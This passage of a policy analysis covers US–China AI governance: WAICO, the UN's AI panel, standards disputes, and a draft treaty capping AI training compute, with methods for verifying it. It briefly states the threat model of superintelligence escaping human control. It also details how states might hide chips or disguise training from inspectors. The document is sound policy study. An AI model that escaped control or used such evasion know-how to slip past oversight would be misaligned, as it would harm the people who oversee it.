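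Dodge and Hochberg also expect China, as a follower, to use international rules to slow the leader down. That argument is weaker at parity, when an equal delay would favour neither side.

Influence could also spread through training. If Chinese experts teach Tanzanian officials to register and test models, those officials will probably write rules that Chinese products already meet. SESEC leaves open whether members will adopt Chinese-led standards. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) argues that the danger extends to China's diplomacy at the UN. Washington has similar ambitions. Bessent said in May that the United States would put "U.S. best practices and U.S. values" into AI models and spread them around the world, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026).

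The State Department responded by drafting a letter telling 35 countries that they would lose their place in the American coalition if they also joined China's organisation, according to *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. All 35 had signed an American statement on AI in June, and some belong to Pax Silica, a U.S.-led group of about two dozen countries that aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals. Kazakhstan, a potential source of important minerals, was the only country known to have joined both the American coalition and China's organisation. China replied that each country has the right to choose its partners, as reported in *China pushes back as US urges countries to pick sides* (2026).

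A threat of exclusion may keep Japan or Australia out of WAICO, but neither was likely to join. The threat is riskier with Kazakhstan, which could decide that free models from neighbouring China are more useful than a non-binding declaration. Washington would have a better chance of keeping Kazakhstan out if it offered the same training and technical help.

### The UN's panel and dialogue

The UN has two AI bodies, which together include Chinese and American experts and officials. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of a temporary UN advisory body, recommended a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue. The General Assembly created both in August 2025.

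| Body | Who takes part | What it does | American position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WAICO | 38 governments | training, joint projects, common standards | not a member |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts acting as individuals, at most two per nationality | one report a year on the evidence, without prescribing policy | voted against the appointments |
| UN global dialogue | governments, with companies and researchers | discussion, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027 | opposes global regulation of AI |

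The assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two. China voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The panel still includes American scientists despite Washington's objection.

WAICO can run a training course or agree on a standard for its members, which neither UN body is set up to do. The scientific panel is more useful for settling facts, because its experts do not represent governments. If it found good evidence that a certain level of skill in biology makes a model dangerous, Washington and Beijing could both cite the finding without adopting a rival's position. But the panel covers only civilian uses and mostly reviews existing research, and its annual report will lag behind models that change every few months.

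### One set of standards or two

While American developers were clearly ahead, other countries' companies had good reason to adopt American tests and tools without any formal agreement. At parity, a hospital in Jakarta can choose between equally good American and Chinese models, and it needs a test that is fair to both. Developers in each country also gain more from having their test results accepted in the other. Parity gives common standards more commercial value, and ISO's voting rules already prevent either country from dictating them.

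It also gives each side more reason to fight over the details. A standard requiring developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model after release would rule out open weights, which Chinese companies rely on. One requiring buyers to be able to inspect a model's weights would rule out most of the best American products. Both rules have reasonable safety arguments, and either could decide who wins a contract.

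China and the United States have both fought over technology standards and cooperated on them. In 2003 China announced that wireless devices sold there would have to use its own security standard, WAPI. It postponed the rule under American pressure, and ISO members rejected the standard in 2006. For 5G mobile networks, Huawei and the American company Qualcomm worked on the same global standard while their governments fought over Huawei's equipment. Phone makers have an incentive to share a standard because a phone that works in only one bloc is worth much less to its owner. The incentive is weaker for AI, since a Chinese chatbot and an American one do not have to connect to each other.

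The most likely result is a partial split. Terms, file formats and ways of measuring cyber skills raise few political questions, so engineers can agree on them. Rules about political content will stay separate, because Beijing will not accept American ideas of free speech and American courts would not allow China's registration test. Regional coordination may deepen the split. The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, whose members include China, Russia and India, has agreed to coordinate AI governance rules and technical standards, according to Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*.

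Some governments are trying to avoid choosing between WAICO and its alternatives. Georgia belongs to WAICO and has also signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, which protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The EU ratified that convention in May 2026, and Japan and Canada have signed it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Joining both causes no legal conflict as long as WAICO's standards are voluntary. One would arise if, for example, WAICO members required a content test that the convention's parties considered censorship.

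### What this would mean for open research

Researchers would benefit from a common standard for reporting test results. If every developer had to disclose its token limits, number of attempts and use of safeguards, a university could tell whether one model outperformed another. Private test sets would remain a problem, because outsiders cannot check them for mistakes. Many ISO standards also cost money, which is a bigger obstacle for students, especially in poorer countries, than for large developers.

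Requiring certification before anyone publishes weights would do more harm, because most academic groups cannot afford $150,000 for one cyber test, as a company can. Regulators could limit the requirement to models above a certain level of computing power or capability. China's registration rules already exempt development that does not provide a service to the Chinese public, so a laboratory there can study a model without registering it. Mutual recognition would at least spare developers a second round of tests.

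Researchers in WAICO countries could gain training, partners and models, provided that Beijing keeps letting its developers publish. Their American colleagues might have to stay out of joint projects if Congress or the White House bars federal money for work with Chinese institutions. Export rules have disrupted standards work before. After Washington blacklisted Huawei in 2019, some American engineers stopped joining technical discussions with the company for fear of breaking the law. BIS issued a rule in 2020 to let them return.

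The UN panel depends on open research more directly than WAICO does. Its experts can assess only the evidence they can obtain, and the companies with the most capable models keep much of theirs secret. Requiring developers to publish the results of dangerous-capability tests, without the tasks or attack code, would give the panel more evidence and help outside scientists.

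## A treaty limiting AI training, with verification

A treaty could stop developers from training stronger models if its members were able to check on each other. International standards can define how to test a model, but they don't limit training. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is an early draft, based partly on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The most detailed draft so far is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit. It has 15 articles, with a commentary on each.

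The researchers want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which they define as AI far more capable than any human, until developers know how to do it safely. That could take decades. They fear that such a system would escape human control and cause human extinction, and argue that even a 10% chance of this justifies a halt.

### What the draft would limit

The draft measures training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes.

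| Training run | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 10^22 operations | no oversight |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 | developer reports the run and opens its code and data to inspectors; American and Chinese inspectors on site must approve it in writing |
| Above 10^24 | banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty, above 10^23 | banned |

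The ban starts at 10^24 operations, one hundredth of the 10^26 threshold that the Biden administration chose for its control on closed models. DeepSeek trained V3 with about 3 × 10^24 operations, so no developer could legally repeat even that 2024 training run.

People could keep using the models that already exist. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 of them had been trained with more than 10^24 operations, and many of these had publicly released weights, which cannot be recalled. The limit on further training is meant to prevent large improvements to existing models.

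Within 120 days, members would have to move every group of AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s into declared, monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. BIS's November 2026 rule sets a threshold for rented computing power that is about 47 times the treaty's. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely, and large data centres could stay where they are. A university with three eight-chip servers in one building would come under monitoring. It could not run Kimi K3 outside a monitored site, because the model's weights alone fill 20 H100s.

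An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the treaty, and each country would have a veto. Members would refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members. If a non-member still tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its data centres. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment.

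### From a training limit to chips and days

At half its maximum 8-bit speed, which is realistic for training, an H100 does about 8.55 × 10^19 operations per day. A cluster of N chips therefore reaches the ban after

10^24 ÷ (N × 8.55 × 10^19) ≈ 11,700 ÷ N days.

| H100s | Days to 10^22 (monitoring) | Days to 10^24 (ban) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 7.3 | 731 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 117 |
| 760 (BIS rental threshold) | 0.15 | 15 |
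| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1.2 |
| 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.1 |

Someone with 16 undeclared chips would need two years to reach the banned level of training. A data centre with 10,000 chips could reach it in little more than a day, so inspectors would have to monitor it continuously rather than visit monthly.

Better algorithms weaken these limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after one year a legal run of 10^24 operations would achieve what now takes 3 × 10^24, which would bring it up to the level of DeepSeek V3.

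The chip limit weakens at the same rate. A capability that takes 16 chips two years to train today would take them 244 days after one year of progress, 81 after two and 27 after three. To preserve the two-year delay, members would have to lower the limit from 16 chips to five after the first year, to fewer than two after the second and to less than a single H100 after the third. Inspectors would soon have to search for home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider impractical and wrong. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the required operations by a factor of 7.2, nearly two years' progress at the average rate.

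### Counting the chips

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, checks that a country's declaration is both correct and complete. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) applies the same distinction to AI. A country could describe every declared data centre accurately and still have a secret one.

Inspectors would start at the factories, since few companies can make AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors would follow each new chip from fabrication through packaging and sale to installation at a declared site. Owners would give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and a broken chip would count as working until officials certified its destruction. The chip-tracking proposal in the U.S. Senate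 would supply part of this system.

Chips already in use are harder to find. Officials would compare owners' declarations with manufacturers' sales records, then visit the sites. But these records have large gaps because smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by late 2025, according to Scher and colleagues.

Satell images and electricity records help find large sites. An H100 draws 700 watts, so 10,000 of them draw seven megawatts before cooling. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a site of that size, are unsure about 1,000 chips, and expect difficulty below 100. Their timetable allows two years to find the smallest clusters, despite the 120-day rule. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of such methods, excludes consumer graphics chips and covers only technical feasibility, not whether governments would let inspectors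 in.

### Checking what the chips do

The simplest check is to limit the speed of the cables that connect chips. Chips that train a model together exchange much more data than chips that answer users' questions, so slow connections allow a data centre to run existing models but make large-scale training impractical. Inspectors and tamper-proof cameras can make sure that nobody replaces the cables, and all of the equipment needed exists.

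Software can also estimate from power use and network traffic whether chips are training a model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but only where the operator cooperated. Nobody had systematically tested such software against an operator who disguised training as something else. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) starts to fill this gap by measuring the electric current in an Nvidia H200, including during training hidden inside work declared as serving users. The measurements cover only one chip, so they don't show whether the method would work in a data centre with 100,000.

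A more demanding method is to repeat some of the work. The operator declares what each chip did, and a device on the network records what went in and out. Inspectors pick samples at random, rerun them on trusted chips and compare the results. If 1% of the declared work is false and inspectors rerun 300 samples, the chance that they pick at least one false one is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%.

Both sides must trust the recording device. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a design, but the device would provide only raw evidence, and inspectors would still need other tools to judge whether the work was allowed.

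Chips that securely report their own use would require fewer visits. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that making these chips secure against a government would take two to five years, and they had seen little progress since. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, Fist, Khan and colleagues write that no AI verification technology is mature and that, on an optimistic count, barely 50 people in the world work on it.

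The draft is also becoming outdated. It focuses on training because in 2025 existing models did not seem able to do much AI research. By August 2026, according to the Institute for Progress, Anthropic's models had clearly outperformed two human researchers on an open problem in AI safety. A treaty signed now would therefore have to check what people ask running models to do, which is harder and more intrusive than detecting training.

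### Inspections, spies and whistleblowers

Members would rely mostly on their own intelligence services to find undeclared sites, and would promise not to obstruct each other's satellites. The other main source would be insiders, because a secret data centre needs builders, cooling engineers and researchers. The draft would ban retaliation against anyone who reports a violation, cancel secrecy contracts that forbid such reports, and offer whistleblowers and their families asylum. But an engineer who exposed a secret military project would depend on the government that ran it for protection, unless they could leave the country and claim asylum.

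Members could also request an inspection of a suspected site, with access within 24 hours and at most 20 inspections per country each year. The Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, which is a serious flaw because either the United States or China can block an inspection of its own territory while they are the council's only members. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the provision is modelled, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it.

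### The ban on research

The draft restricts research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, because better algorithms could weaken the limits on training. It also restricts work on training across scattered sites, on better AI chips and on better ways to make them. Officials would classify each restricted topic as monitored or banned. Members could not fund, teach or publish banned research, though work on specific uses such as medical diagnosis would stay legal.

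American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, but about 70,000 people attend the top conferences. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) concludes that AI research is harder to detect than earlier kinds of restricted research because it needs relatively few chips. The paper suggests secure channels for whistleblowers, monitoring of published papers and research into lie detection. Monitoring papers would miss researchers who don't publish, and a ban on publication would leave fewer papers to monitor.

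The research ban conflicts with open science more than any other part of the draft. A limit on chips restricts the size of experiments, but scientists can still discuss any idea. American export rules exempt published research, whereas the treaty would keep a banned result from everyone, including the researcher's own students. A doctoral student in China or the United States who happened to find how to halve the cost of training would have to report it to a government agency and leave it out of the thesis.

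In the United States, the student could go to court. Scher and colleagues point to the law on nuclear secrets, which treats weapons design information as secret from the moment somebody creates it, but they concede that its constitutionality is unresolved. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine from describing how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

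The ban would also hinder safety research, because outsiders could not check a method that nobody is allowed to publish. The draft allows exceptions for safety evaluations, but the ban could still cover a safety method that also made models more capable.

Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they accept it here because the training limits would otherwise fail. Their reasoning holds for a halt of decades. A two-year halt could work without the research ban, because at the average rate of improvement, legal training runs would improve only ninefold, and negotiators could set the limit low enough to allow for that.

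### The comparison with nuclear arms control

Scher and colleagues cite arms-control precedents for almost every article of their draft treaty. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, much as the draft would cap training. The START I treaty of 1991 led to hundreds of inspections. The IAEA monitors more than 700 facilities, with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. These examples show that rivals can accept intrusive checks, though Scher and colleagues concede that precedents do not prove their own treaty would work.

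The comparison with nuclear arms control is strongest for hardware, because advanced chips, like enriched uranium, are scarce and hard to make in secret. Training runs are harder to detect than nuclear tests. Foreign instruments can pick up the shaking from a test, but a training run happens inside a building that may look the same when it is serving customers. Unlike nuclear weapons, AI models also become three times cheaper to build every year because of published mathematics, and they can be copied onto a hard drive.

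The nuclear record also falls short of what Scher and colleagues want, because they consider a single superintelligence outside their treaty as dangerous as a large nuclear war. The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left and built a bomb.

### Costs and objections

Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would mean forgoing useful AI, hurting industry and financial markets, giving up the American lead, risking leaks of sensitive information and creating some openings for authoritarian abuse. To limit leaks, the treaty would bar inspectors from taking data away and could allow less intrusive checks at military sites. On abuse, they reply that without a treaty a private company will probably build superintelligence, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of it. That answer will persuade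 people who expect superintelligence soon, but everyone else will see official monitoring of scientists as a definite harm with a speculative benefit.

The most detailed criticism is of a similar plan from 2026, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which describes how American and Chinese action could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that fear of a common danger does not settle who keeps the technological lead. He argues that Washington would reject a deal that let China catch up, and that Beijing would see one that preserved a decisive American advantage as containment. Friedman also doubts that China could credibly disclose work linked to its military or that an American president could quickly reorganise private data centres. *AI 2040* gives its plan a 3% to 15% chance of happening and estimates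 a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously weakened within ten years.

Friedman argues that inspections to catch cheating still require trust, because each side has to believe the other's initial count of its chips and that inspectors are not spying. Rodriguez and Cox, in a summary of the plan, reply that about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that countries could declare, and that a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the declared ones. That reply works less well for the 2025 draft, which halts the declared projects too, so a secret project would only need to make progress while the others were stopped.

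Enforcement has a similar gap. A threat to bomb a data centre might deter a small country outside the treaty, but it is much less credible against the United States or China, because both have nuclear weapons. If either cheated, the other's most realistic response would be to resume training.

Political will has grown since Scher and colleagues conceded that there was not enough. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the U.S. government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (reproduced in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The signatories asked for the means to slow down later but did not call for a slowdown now. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that Sam Altman discussed such tools with the White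 House. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, urged American and Chinese officials to discuss pacing in September, but warned against expecting a treaty from those talks.

### What parity does to the incentives

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that an agreement may be unnecessary if chip controls and well-protected weights preserve the American lead. At parity, the United States no longer has that alternative, and it would not give up a lead by signing a treaty. Beijing also has more reason to sign, because a freeze would keep its developers level with American ones instead of behind them. Parity would also remove part of Friedman's dispute over who keeps the lead.

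Even with equally capable models, American companies would still have more hardware than Chinese ones, so they could run many more copies of existing models under the treaty. The ban on research into better chips would also keep China's chipmakers behind Nvidia and TSMC, and Washington could use its veto on the council to block sales of chipmaking equipment to them. Beijing would probably demand exemptions or a larger share of the world's chips. American officials would worry that China could use those chips to race ahead if the treaty collapsed.

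As with any joint delay, cheating is more tempting at parity, but the amount of hardware needed still offers some protection. A secret training run of 10^26 operations, 100 times the treaty's limit, would take about 117 days on 10,000 H100s or about 12 days on 100,000.

The country with more chips could hide more of them. If it had the equivalent of ten million H100s, 1% would be enough for the 12-day run. Chinese officials would therefore have good reason to fear a hidden American cluster, while American officials would worry about smuggled chips and Chinese military sites. Both sides may be most tempted by secret research. If a new method cut the computation needed for training by a factor of ten, a run that had required 100,000 chips could be done with 10,000 hidden ones, and inspectors who only counted chips would not detect the improvement.

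### Developing verification before a treaty

Nuclear verification took decades to develop. The 1963 test ban left out underground explosions because they were hard to detect. The Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, ran Project Vela to improve detection. A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but it entered into force only in 1990, two years after American and Soviet scientists had measured explosions at each other's test sites.

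Fist and colleagues want the United States to start the equivalent work for AI now, whether or not a treaty follows. They propose a consortium, led jointly by CAISI and industry, that would give engineers hardware to experiment on, since one rack of advanced chips can cost more than $3 million. In one of its competitions, teams would make mock agreements about how to use small clusters, then compete for prizes by cheating undetected or proving that another team had cheated. The consortium would also help build a pilot data centre whose operators could prove what it was running. Separately, intelligence agencies would improve their ability to find foreign chips, in case governments want an agreement before the verification technology is ready. The Institute for Progress also recommends using the non-binding U.S.–China dialogue to prepare verification measures.

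Some of this work has begun. Amodo, an engineering company, says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that it is building a pilot system that records network traffic on a rack of H200s and reruns part of the work. Another company, Lucid Computing, operates H100 servers on which a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including failures. Amodo would profit from demand for such equipment, so Lucid's published failures may be the better guide to what works.

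These projects aim to prove narrow claims, for example that certain chips are only running existing models. Such proof could be useful even without a treaty, for instance to check that a Chinese company renting chips abroad was complying with its licence. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the initial hardware for a worldwide system would cost several billion dollars and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

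Verification research also fits well with open science. Neither Washington nor Beijing would trust a recording device whose design it could not inspect, so engineers have a practical reason to publish their designs and let outsiders try to break them. University groups could take part without access to any developer's best model. But secure chips are probably years away, so governments that wanted to limit training in 2027 would have to rely mainly on inspectors, cameras and slow network cables.
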